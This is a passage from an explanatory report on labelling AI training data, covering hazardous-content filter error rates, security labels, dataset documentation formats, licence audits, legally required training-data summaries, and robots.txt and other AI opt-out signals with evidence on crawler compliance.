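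Software may be more useful as an assistant to human reviewers. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (2026), a paper on reviewing government documents before release, cites earlier work in which automatic classification made reviewers substantially faster and more accurate. It also cites a test in which ChatGPT classified no better than older methods, although the explanations it gave were promising.

### Errors in a trillion tokens

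Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a large training corpus contains trillions of them. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) use O'Brien and colleagues' filter to illustrate the problem with poor labels. They describe it as a hazardous-biology classifier with 44% precision at 98% recall that removed over 8% of the training data.

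Suppose those figures held for a corpus of one trillion tokens. The exact share removed was 8.42%, which would be 84.2 billion tokens. At 44.02% precision, 37.1 billion of these are hazardous and 47.1 billion are harmless. At 98.21% recall, the 37.1 billion are 98.21% of all the hazardous text, which totals 37.7 billion tokens. The filter misses about 0.68 billion of them, or roughly 550,000 documents at the average length of about 1,220 tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' main corpus.

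The calculation is only an illustration, because its inputs come from different collections. The keyword list flagged 8.42% of some 410 million web documents, but O'Brien and colleagues measured its precision and recall on 30,330 test documents. Most of these were scientific papers or rewritten versions of papers, and 36% were hazardous. The published percentages imply that the list flagged about 69% of the harmless test documents. The rate can't be that high on the web documents, because the list flagged only 8.42% of them. The figures are also for the keyword list alone, not the trained classifier that O'Brien and colleagues built as a second stage.

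Part of the test was also biased against the list. To make the test more varied, O'Brien and colleagues added web pages that the list had already flagged and had a language model judge them, so every harmless page among them counted as a false alarm. Without these pages, precision was 58.28%. The recall figure is biased in the list's favor because web pages that the list had missed never entered the test, so the list's recall on ordinary web text is unknown.

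The base rate makes the biggest difference. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *t* the share of the corpus removed, then precision = *rb*/*t*. The first column below uses the published figures as they stand, which imply a base rate of 3.8%. The second uses the same recall and share removed, but a base rate of only one hazardous token in a thousand.

| Billions of tokens | Base rate 3.8% | Base rate 0.1% |
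|---|---|---|
| Hazardous text in the corpus | 37.7 | 1.0 |
| Rightly removed | 37.1 | 0.98 |
| Wrongly removed | 47.1 | 83.2 |
| Missed | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Precision | 44% | 1.2% |

In the second case almost 99% of the removed text is harmless, but a developer who looked only at recall and the total removed would see no difference. To tell the two cases apart, somebody has to read a random sample of the real corpus, including some text the filter kept.

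Both kinds of error are spread unevenly. The wrongly removed text is mostly on subjects close to the hazardous one, such as immunology and vaccine research, so losing 5% of a corpus could remove a large part of what a model would learn about medicine. Missed text matters more if a model can learn from a small amount of it. Shilov and colleagues worried that larger models need less, so they looked for training methods that tolerate missing labels.

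### Binding a label to its data

A correct label also has to stay with its data. The simplest method is to store the label in a field inside the file, such as a document property, but anyone with an editor can change it. Two NATO standards provide a sturdier method. STANAG 4774 specifies how to write a confidentiality label in XML, a text format that software can parse. The label names the security policy it follows, the classification and any further categories. A reader must hold all of the restrictive categories, such as compartments, but only one of the permissive categories, such as the countries on a release list. STANAG 4778 specifies how to attach the label inside the file, in a wrapper around it, or in a separate record that points to it.

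The labeller can also add a digital signature. Software computes a short fingerprint of the label and data together and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that neither has changed. The signature proves who attached the label, but not that the label is right. Someone can still delete the label and signature together and pass on the bare text, so the signature helps only if the receiving program refuses unlabelled data.

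The Trusted Data Format, which began in the US intelligence agencies and now has an open version, encrypts data so that anyone who removes the label can't read what is left. In the open version, a file contains the encrypted data, the access policy and an encrypted copy of the decryption key. To open the file, a program sends a request to a key server, which compares the requester's attributes with the policy and decrypts the key if they match. A cryptographic checksum ties the policy to the key, so the server can detect whether somebody has substituted a looser policy.

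Here the key server controls access only until an approved program decrypts the file. Ordinary training and an agent's context both need readable text, so the file has to be decrypted for either use. After that, the label stays with the text only if each program that handles it also copies the label.

### Where labels come off

Many ordinary operations fail to copy a file's label. Pasting a paragraph into an email copies the words but not the file's properties. Converting a PDF to plain text usually drops hidden fields, and software that cleans web text for training often deletes repeated headers and footers, including any classification banner. Even a conversion that keeps every word changes the file's bytes, so the old signature no longer matches. The converter then has to sign the new file, and everyone who later uses that file has to trust the converter.

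Search systems for language models typically split documents into passages of a few hundred words and retrieve each passage separately. If the banner appears only on page one, later passages have no marking unless the software attaches the document's label to each of them. Classifiers can also miss content in long documents. In Dobrovolskyi's tests, the models received only the first 6,000 characters of each file, so their labels may be wrong for the rest of the file.

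Any method that depends on particular words fails on translations, since an English keyword list won't match a French version of the same paper. Synthetic rewriting, where a language model turns existing text into new training material, can remove every recognisable phrase. Under Denning's rule, the rewrite would inherit its source's label, but the software has to keep track of the source. To build their classifier, O'Brien and colleagues had a model rewrite each hazardous paper as a lecture, an exam and an article, and kept the hazard label on all three. They got about two-thirds of their hazardous training examples this way. An inherited label can be too strict if the rewrite leaves out the dangerous detail.

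Labels on single tokens are fragile too, because different models split text differently. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, labelled one model's tokens and then had to transfer the labels to another model's tokens. Where a marked token covered only part of a new token, they marked the whole new token. This is sensible, but it causes label creep on a very small scale, because each conversion can only make the labels stricter.

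### Choosing a threshold

A classifier gives each item a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which an item gets the label. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. If the score is a true probability *p* that the item is hazardous, labelling the item has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*W*, where *W* is the loss from a wrong label. Leaving it unlabelled has an expected loss of *pM*, where *M* is the loss from missing a hazardous item. Labelling therefore has the lower expected loss whenever *p* > *W*/(*W* + *M*).

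O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold of their trained classifier at 0.0105. If the classifier's scores were true probabilities, that choice would imply that missing a document is about 94 times as bad as wrongly removing one. They did say they preferred to remove too much, but classifier scores are often not true probabilities, and thresholds don't carry over from one classifier to another. Chen and colleagues chose 0.939 for a similar purpose. Rathi and Radford mostly chose the threshold with the best F1, which weights precision and recall equally, regardless of how much harm each error does.

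The harm from a labelling error also depends on who uses the label. A developer who wrongly drops a harmless article from a training corpus loses almost nothing, but an agent that wrongly treats a patient's chart as forbidden may delay treatment. An organisation using the same labels for both purposes should probably store the score as well as the label, so each enforcement point can apply its own threshold.

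### Choosing what to label

Giving a whole dataset one label takes little work, and it suits facts that hold for everything in the dataset, such as a licence. It is a crude way to mark sensitivity, because a single dangerous file either causes the whole collection to be restricted or is let through with the rest.

Labelling each document separately is more precise, but one label may not suit everything in a document. Thornton and colleagues gave each document one label, so a billing clerk can see either all of a record that contains both a diagnosis and a billing code, or none of it. Long documents are also more likely to get a wrong label. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier reads documents in chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. If each chunk had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a 20-chunk document would have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰)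 of being wrongly flagged.

Portion marks, which label each paragraph separately, solve the billing clerk's problem but take more work, and many documents lack them. The marking guide from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) makes portion marks optional on unclassified documents, though an author who marks one portion must mark every portion. Software that finds no portion marks on a document containing controlled unclassified information (CUI) has to treat every paragraph as CUI.

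Token labels, the finest kind, can matter because models learn from fragments of documents. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from short quotations in English web pages. With only document labels, a developer would have to remove the whole page or leave the French in. But people can't label tokens by hand at any useful scale, and the right label depends on context, since "virus" may refer to an infection or a computer program.

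Rathi and Radford therefore used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that can be described in words. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, extended the mark to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, and trained a small classifier on the results. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.894 on web text, compared with 0.941 for their document classifier, but the two scores use different reference labels. Its error rate of about 11% measures disagreement with the feature-based labels, which Rathi and Radford describe as noisy, so the true error rate may be higher or lower.

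## Recording origin and permitted use in dataset documentation

Dataset creators usually record a dataset's origin, consent terms and licence in its documentation, because software can rarely infer them from the text. Researchers designed the earliest documentation formats for people to read, while newer formats have fields that a program can parse. The EU and California now require AI developers to publish summaries of their training data.

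### Forms for human readers

Manufacturers of electronic components supply each part with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a similar document for datasets, because developers were using data without knowing its limits and the resulting models could reproduce biases that nobody had looked for.

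In the documentation, a dataset's creators explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, which uses suit it, how they will distribute it and who will maintain it. Several of their answers provide facts needed to set usage restrictions, such as whether the data includes confidential material, whether the people in it consented and can withdraw, whether third parties have imposed licence terms, and whether there are tasks the dataset should not be used for.

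Gebru and colleagues worded the datasheet questions to discourage yes/no answers. They did not want software to fill in the answers, because the questions were partly meant to make dataset creators think before collecting data. They did not intend datasheets to track provenance or prove what a dataset contains. Product teams that tried the questions tended to avoid a separate section on legal and ethical matters, so Gebru and colleagues spread those questions among the others. On lawyers' advice, they replaced questions about legal compliance with questions about relevant facts. They acknowledge that an honest datasheet can expose a company to legal risk.

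Emily Bender and Batya Friedman's data statements, also from 2018, describe language data. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists the statements' main headings: why the creators chose the texts, which variety of language they contain, who the speakers and annotators were, and in what situation people spoke or wrote. This information helps a developer judge whose language a model will learn, but it doesn't include which uses of the data are permitted.

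Other formats are shorter. The dataset nutrition label, modelled on food packaging, is meant to raise data quality with a brief standard summary. Google's data cards began as a lightweight datasheet. The template in *Data Cards* (2022) has boxes for the dataset's purpose and for its known suitable and unsuitable uses. It is limited to known uses because no one can list every possible use.

### Formats that a program can read

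Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues (2024), in *Croissant*, introduced the main machine-readable format for documenting datasets, which the industry consortium MLCommons maintains. Its first purpose was convenience, and according to *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024), it makes datasets easier to find and lets common training tools load them directly. Croissant builds on schema.org, a vocabulary that websites already use to describe their contents to search engines. A Croissant record is a small text file with the dataset's name, creator, licence and the addresses of its data files. The licence field is compulsory. A responsible-AI extension adds fields for information found in data cards, such as limitations and collection methods.

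MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) added guidance on provenance and conditions of use in version 1.1. Creators can attach provenance to a whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value, so they can record who wrote each annotation. They can express conditions of use with the DUO codes for consent or with ODRL, a web standard for writing permissions and constraints.

The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies that includes IBM and Pfizer, wrote provenance standards for business data, whether or not the data is used for AI. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, reports that the group reduced 53 candidate standards to eight. They cover, among other things, a dataset's source, legal rights, privacy protections, date, method of generation, and intended uses and restrictions. Nineteen members wrote version 1.0.0, published in July 2024, according to Cybersecurity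 Dive. The standards body OASIS then formed a committee to refine it. The committee's first draft was open for comment until 12 June 2026, according to OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026).

Here is a record for an invented dataset, simplified from Croissant's layout:

| Field | Entry | What software could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Link to the record for "Clinic Notes 2.0" | Open that record and compare its restrictions |
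| Licence | Link to CC BY-NC 4.0, which requires credit and bars commercial use | Compare the link with a list of acceptable licences |
| Consent | "Patients agreed in writing to diabetes research and may withdraw." | Show it to a person |
| Restrictions | DUO codes for diabetes research and not-for-profit use | Compare them with the project's stated purpose and the user's status |
| Unsuitable uses | "Do not use for insurance decisions." | Show it to a person |

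A language model could interpret the two free-text entries, but the control would then depend on the model reading them correctly. The consent entry is also a fixed sentence, so it does not show which patients have withdrawn consent since the creator wrote it.

A Croissant record can state how a dataset may be used, but somebody still has to build an enforcement point that checks those restrictions. The record usually contains the addresses of the data, not the data itself, so a program can download the files without reading the restrictions. With the encrypted Trusted Data Format, by contrast, a key server can refuse to release the decryption key. In its announcement of Croissant 1.1, MLCommons (2026) states that agents can automatically verify whether a proposed use is permitted, but it overstates what the format does by calling it an "active enforcer".

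The check also depends on accurate codes. The MLCommons specification describes one example as a policy for general research use, but the example's code permits "Health or Medical or Biomedical Use", which is narrower. A program would apply the code despite this mismatch, which a careful reader would notice.

### How much of the form people fill in

MLCommons counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata. That count doesn't show how many creators have described their restrictions, because Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI datasets and models, generates such records automatically. Its software can infer only structural facts from the files.

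Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin checked the pages of 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four hosting sites, for *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025, first published in 2023). They used a list based largely on datasheets and recorded only whether the information for each item was present, not whether it was correct. Previous uses appeared on 95% of pages and licence terms on 79%, but information on confidentiality appeared on 4% and uses to avoid on 2%. Of the 38 datasets about people, two had information on consent.

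Rondina and colleagues found that dataset creators tend to supply whatever information the hosting site has a field for. For example, all the pages on OpenML and the UCI repository gave licence terms, compared with 48% on Hugging Face. A compulsory consent field might therefore get more creators to record consent than another set of guidelines would, although people can fill it in carelessly.

Larger, newer studies also find many missing entries. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) covers 554,300 Hugging Face datasets, of which 12.9% have a task tag and 10.2% have a language tag. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) reports that data cards give the most detail on technical matters and little on privacy, law and limitations.

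Research papers document datasets more fully. In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) looked for 30 Croissant fields in 602 papers introducing mostly popular datasets, and found 64% of the fields documented on average. In the 102 papers checked by hand, 35.6% of the responsible-AI fields were missing, compared with 11.9% of the core fields. Across all 602 papers, more than 90% discussed limitations, but fewer than a quarter gave collection dates.

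Arda and colleagues want language models to draft the records, because creators added more than 32,000 datasets a month to Hugging Face in 2025. In their test, reviewers rated 83.4% of a model's entries fully correct. The models were weakest on long responsible-AI fields, where the relevant facts are scattered through a paper. Automatic drafting loses the reflection that Gebru and colleagues wanted, but with so many datasets, most forms would probably be left empty otherwise. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, made responsible-AI metadata compulsory for dataset submissions in 2026, which at least gives authors a reason to complete it.

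### Missing and wrong licences

Mahari and colleagues audited 1,858 datasets from 44 popular collections used for fine-tuning. They gathered every licence shown on three sites (GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code) and in the original papers, then looked for one that the authors had given to the data itself and not just to the accompanying code. The three sites showed no licence for 69–72% of the datasets. After this search, 31% still had none.

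They also report that the licences on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code were too permissive in 29%, 27% and 16% of cases. These figures are easy to misread, because they count a blank as too permissive if the real licence restricts use. The published counts allow a narrower comparison, using only the 432 datasets that Mahari and colleagues found to be limited to non-commercial or academic use:

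| What the site showed for the 432 restricted datasets | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to commercial use | 58 (13%) | 122 (28%) | 7 (2%) |
| No licence | 374 (87%) | 217 (50%) | 256 (59%) |
| Some restriction on use | 0 | 93 (22%) | 169 (39%) |

Blanks were therefore more common than false permissions on all three sites. Mahari and colleagues think the wrong labels mostly come from contributors who mistake the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data. The count of 432 is debatable because it includes datasets made with OpenAI's models. OpenAI's terms of use forbid using the models' output to build competing models, and Mahari and colleagues treat this restriction as a non-commercial licence.

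Even a correct licence label may not be enough to rely on. Permissive licences allow almost any use but commonly require copies to include the licence text and a copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) audited 1,015 datasets with permissive labels and found that 2.3% included both.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret a missing licence. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) follows the usual copyright rule that the owner of code without a licence has reserved all rights. Mahari and colleagues argue that creators who attached no licence have imposed no conditions, so a developer can often use the data commercially, depending on the country and the developer's tolerance for risk. Assuming that all rights are reserved seems safer for an automatic filter, but it would exclude most of what the hosting sites offer.

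### What happens to restrictions when datasets are merged

When several licences apply to a collection, Mahari and colleagues take the strictest value of each condition separately, as in Denning's join. This can fail with share-alike licences, which require anyone who adapts the material to release the result under the same licence. If two parts have different share-alike licences, there may be no single licence that satisfies both, and the only safe label for an adaptation of the two is "do not distribute". Mahari and colleagues report that developers who repackage collections with several licences frequently overwrite the original terms, sometimes with looser ones.

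A developer can avoid some of this by keeping each part's licence with that part. Mahari and colleagues built a tool that generates a "data provenance card", which, like a bibliography, links to each source and its terms. Someone merging two collections can join their cards end to end. Large web corpora often have one licence for the whole compilation instead. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) gives Dolma and FineWeb as examples. Such a licence covers the compiler's rights in the collection but doesn't settle the rights in each page.

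Training a model also merges datasets, and the restrictions on them are rarely carried forward. A popular text-search model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has a permissive licence, but of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no licence and three have share-alike terms. At least 1,656 applications use the model. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application on GitHub. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Among the chains with a licence at every step, share-alike terms on the dataset reached the application in 4.7% of cases, and the rate was below 7% for every other kind of restrictive licence. Permissive licences reached the application in 95.1% of cases.

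That last figure is weak evidence that developers copy permissive labels faithfully, because they seem to choose permissive licences whatever they build on, and a match may often be a coincidence. Losing a label also doesn't always breach the licence, because it is legally unsettled whether a model counts as an adaptation of its training data. The loss matters more for licences written for AI models, which prohibit particular uses such as surveillance. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has such a licence. Of the 321 applications that use StarCoder and declare a licence, 314 dropped its terms, so someone building on those applications would see no sign of the prohibition.

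Software could catch some of these conflicts. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, built a prototype with rules for almost 200 licence clauses and report that it can solve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications. But such a tool needs a record of what a model was trained on, and only 7.1% of Hugging Face models list their training datasets in the site's metadata. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) reports that automatically generated component inventories for 97,940 models scored an average of 54 out of 100 for completeness.

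### The summaries that the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official template. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline". Providers first identify themselves and the model. They then describe their sources by type: public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, user data, synthetic data and any others. Finally, they explain how they dealt with limits on text and data mining, such as opt-out signals on websites, and how they removed illegal content.

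The EU duty to publish a summary of a model's training data began on 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. REVERA's *EU Introduces Mandatory Template for the Public Summary for AI models* puts the maximum fine for not publishing at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anyone who modifies a model has to summarise only the data they added, so readers also need the original developer's summary to learn about the rest.

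Under the Act's preamble, summaries of training data should be broad in scope and not technically detailed, and the law firm Slaughter and May notes that licensed data needs less disclosure. A novelist could learn from such a summary that a developer used private collections of books, but probably not whether her own book was among them.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for published summaries in January 2026. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They did find four from smaller or more open projects, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that did not mention the Act. They scored all five with a set of 242 checks:

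| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik (SpeakLeash) | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33% | 25% |

In the Phi-4 document, Microsoft answered a question about whether it had trained on public data by saying that it follows the relevant laws on personal information. Bria scored well partly because it reported using only licensed data, and the template requires little information about such data. A high score therefore means that a provider completed the form properly, but the provider may not have revealed much. The search took place seven months before anyone could be fined, so its results are a poor guide to how the large developers behave under enforcement.

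California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems made available since January 2022 and requires developers to provide a high-level summary of their training data with 12 categories of information, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). Developers must describe the sources of their data, say when they collected it, and disclose whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information (Tech Newsday, *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, 2026).

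xAI sued to overturn the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and compels speech. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, describes the law as "modest on its face". On 5 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continues, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed, and briefs from outside groups were due in July. According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by a policy group that supports the law, Anthropic and OpenAI are working to comply.

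Neither of these duties restricts which data a developer may use. A developer that trains a commercial model on a dataset licensed only for non-commercial use, and discloses this, has met its duty to publish a summary even if it has broken the licence.

### When documentation has changed a training set

Documentation has kept data out of some training sets, but only where somebody chose to act on it before training. The Common Pile, an eight-terabyte collection of openly licensed text, includes a source only if its builders were confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence. They left out OpenAlex, YouTube Commons and a Hacker News dataset because they could not trust the licence information. They still warn that the collection may contain some wrongly licensed text.

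The builders of The Stack v2, a large collection of computer code, also filtered by licence but included files with no licence. *Cracks in The Stack* compares the recorded origin of these files with a separate index of public code and finds that even the smaller version contains hundreds of thousands of files that originated in projects with restrictive licences. Programmers copy files from one project to another, often without the licence.

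Both filters relied on licence information, so their results depended on who had supplied it and how the builders handled missing entries. A licence filter alone would have accepted Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books that circulated with a permissive licence. Only a record of where the books came from would have revealed that they were pirated. A Danish rights group forced the collection's withdrawal in 2023, after several companies had trained models on it.

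Lawsuits now give developers a stronger reason to check where their data came from. In a case that authors brought against Anthropic, a US federal court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and a judge approved the settlement in July 2026. The outcome depended on how the company had obtained the books, and a licence tag does not record that.

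Rights holders who can't count on developers to read a licence can require them to accept terms before getting the data. Jewitt and colleagues recommend doing this through contracts or gated access. Either has to be in place before the first public release.

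## Opt-out signals and canary strings

People who publish on the open web usually can't make AI developers accept terms before using their pages. They can attach a signal to ask developers not to train on the pages, but they depend on developers to look for it. People who write AI tests similarly mark documents with a canary string, a unique run of characters, to ask developers to leave those documents out of training.

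### How a crawler reads robots.txt

The oldest opt-out signal is robots.txt, a text file at a fixed address on a website. Since 1994 site owners have used it to list which pages crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, may fetch. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, published a formal version in 2022. A short file might contain:

```
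User-agent: *
Allow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, has its own group of rules here, so it ignores the general group marked with an asterisk. When two rules match an address, the longer one applies, so GPTBot may fetch pages under /press/ but nothing else. Anthropic's ClaudeBot has no group of its own, so it follows the general rule and may fetch the whole site.

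Large developers use different crawler names for different purposes, so site owners can allow one use and refuse another. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) lists three for OpenAI: GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot for search, and ChatGPT-User for opening a page at a user's request. Google-Extended is only a name used in robots.txt, not a separate crawler. Googlebot fetches the pages either way, and a Google-Extended rule controls whether Google may use them for some of its generative models.

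Under the IETF standard for robots.txt, a missing file means crawlers may fetch everything, so an owner who has never heard of AI crawlers gets the same result as one who welcomes them. The standard also states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization", and a program that ignores them can still download the page.

### One preference for every developer

An owner who blocks crawlers by name has to keep the list up to date. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, found in its survey *AI preferences and opt-out signals* that 38.1% of the sites it crawled blocked GPTBot but only 29.9% blocked Google-Extended. Some owners may have meant to treat OpenAI and Google differently, but others probably didn't know about Google-Extended.

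The IETF's AI Preferences working group is writing a shared vocabulary to replace such lists. The August 2026 draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), covers two uses, training and search. Training means using content to change the learned parameters of a model that generates synthetic content, so training a face-recognition system on somebody's photos would fall outside the definition. Search means selecting pages and directing people to them with a link, and excludes AI summaries.

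An owner can write `train-ai=n, search=y`, and the reader's software marks each use as allowed, disallowed or unknown. If several statements about the same page conflict, a single refusal outweighs any number of permissions, much as Denning's join keeps the stricter label. A contract can override all of these statements. `Train-AI=n`, with capital letters, and `train-ai="n"`, with quotation marks, both count as unknown, so a typing mistake could turn a refusal into an unknown preference without the owner noticing. Keller and Thomson take no position on what a developer should do with such a preference.

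The working group is behind schedule. The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page gave August 2026 as the target for the vocabulary and for a companion draft on attaching preferences to pages. IETF minutes show that the group had removed many of the contentious terms by March, but the mailing list shows a new version of the vocabulary in September and unresolved issues in November. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that members have largely agreed on what "training" and "search" mean but are still arguing about other uses, such as an AI system retrieving a page to answer a live question.

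On 30 October 2026, Anthropic's Kevin Kelley proposed in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* that site owners state their AI training preferences in an ordinary robots.txt group, with the usual Allow and Disallow lines, under an invented crawler name, `__usage_ai-training`. A new name is safer than a new kind of line because Google's software discards robots.txt lines it doesn't recognise, as Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*. But the general group, marked with an asterisk, never matches the new name, so a site that already blocks every crawler has not expressed a training preference through this shared signal.

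No company had confirmed by early November that it was acting on the token. Microsoft will start doing so on 1 February 2027 and Google in early 2027, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. Anthropic has begun work on it but has given no date, and OpenAI says in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* that it will support the token "in the coming months". Meta has made no commitment, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*. The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, though Cooper thinks adoption by the four companies could make it the standard in practice.

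### Content signals, licences and credentials

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of websites, introduced content signals in September 2025. A site owner adds a line to robots.txt such as `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no`, and a third setting covers the use of a page as input to an AI answer. The proposal also went to the IETF as *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025), but the working group has not adopted it. Cloudflare adds the line to robots.txt files it manages for customers, so some of these labels reflect Cloudflare's default rather than the owner's decision.

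Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets websites set licence terms as well as allow or refuse use. A line in robots.txt points to a machine-readable file of terms, which may require attribution, or payment each time a crawler fetches a page or a model uses it in an answer. A group of publishers and web companies launched RSL in September 2025 and released version 1.0 that December. The October 2026 commitments to the training token don't include payment, so RSL still depends on developers who are willing to negotiate or a network company that will block unlicensed crawlers.

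Robots.txt and its extensions apply to a website, while content credentials apply to a single file. Content credentials are a signed record, embedded in an image or video, of who made it and how. The creator can include an assertion that others may not use the file for AI training. The industry coalition behind the credentials moved this assertion out of its core specification, and a separate Creator Assertions Working Group now maintains it. As with other signed labels, any change to the assertion can be detected, but the assertion is lost when a website strips the metadata from an uploaded photo or somebody takes a screenshot.

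### How many sites refuse

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited the websites behind three large training collections and documented the first wave of opt-outs. Within about a year, site owners had used robots.txt to close off at least 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection, and at least 28% of the text from its most important actively maintained sources.

Later estimates depend mainly on the sites counted. In July 2025, almost 21% of the 1,000 most popular sites had rules for GPTBot, according to *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (2025), although a rule can also grant access. In September 2026, Zyte, a company that sells web-scraping tools, estimated in *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* that nearly 40% of top sites were closed to AI crawlers that obey robots.txt.

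By contrast, Mehri and colleagues found that few young software companies block AI crawlers. They randomly sampled 600 companies from the directory of the start-up investor Y Combinator and could determine the crawler rules for 569. Of these, 18 (3.2%) blocked an AI training crawler and three (0.5%) blocked an AI search crawler. Content-Signal lines appeared on 26 sites (4.6%). These companies want people and machines to find them, and their pages are mostly marketing, so the result is weak evidence about publishers. Mehri and colleagues sell measurements of how visible companies are in AI answers, but they fixed their main counting rules before collecting the data.

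Publishers can lose out when AI companies crawl their sites but send them few visitors. Cloudflare estimated that in June 2025 Google crawled about 14 times for every visitor it sent to a website, OpenAI 1,700 times and Anthropic 73,000 times. These ratios may be too high because visits from apps don't always show where the visitor came from. Some publishers now disallow all bots by default instead of listing the crawlers to block. The Wall Street Journal began doing so in November 2026, according to *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026).

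### Whether crawlers comply

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, ran the most careful test of compliance so far. Over 40 days, they tracked 130 bots that identify themselves and tightened the robots.txt files on their university's websites in steps, from a request to wait between downloads to a ban on the whole site. A bot that complies with a complete ban downloads only robots.txt, so they measured the share of each bot's requests that went to that file, where 1 is perfect compliance.

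Bots complied less as the rules became stricter, which is a problem for anyone who opts out with a complete ban. Crawlers that analyse search rankings complied most, closely followed by AI assistants and AI search crawlers, though individual bots varied widely. Such tests identify bots only by the names they give, so a scraper using GPTBot's name makes OpenAI appear less compliant than it is, and one posing as an ordinary browser isn't counted among the named bots. Earlier work reviewed in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) also indicates that major AI crawlers generally respect robots.txt and that impostors account for some of the apparent violations.

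Sometimes the dispute is about whether robots.txt applies at all. *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* (Southern, 2026) describes data showing that ChatGPT's page fetcher reaches sites that disallow it. OpenAI states in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply because a user asked for the page. This is defensible, since nobody expects a browser to consult robots.txt. But the text still enters the model's context, even if the publisher wants to keep it away from AI systems.

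ScalePost, a company that tracks AI traffic, counted roughly a billion requests in 30 days from the crawlers of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI across more than 50 publisher properties. Only 0.15% were for robots.txt. This widely quoted figure is weaker evidence of non-compliance than it looks, because it still amounts to about 1.5 million requests, or up to 1,000 a day for each property if they were evenly spread. A crawler needs to read the file only about once a day to stay current, so the low percentage is equally compatible with full compliance and with crawlers reading the file and ignoring it.

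### When ignoring a signal breaks the law

In the European Union, Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rights holder has reserved that use in an appropriate way, such as by machine-readable means for online content. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations. Signatories to a voluntary code of practice on how to do this promise to use crawlers that follow robots.txt and to honour other machine-readable reservations. ScrapingBee's *Parsing TDMRep and AI.txt* counts 23 signatories as of July 2026, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft.

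The law leaves open what counts as machine-readable. The New York Times reserves its rights in a comment at the top of its robots.txt file. ScrapingBee's scanner skips comments because they are meant for people, but a language model could easily understand this one.

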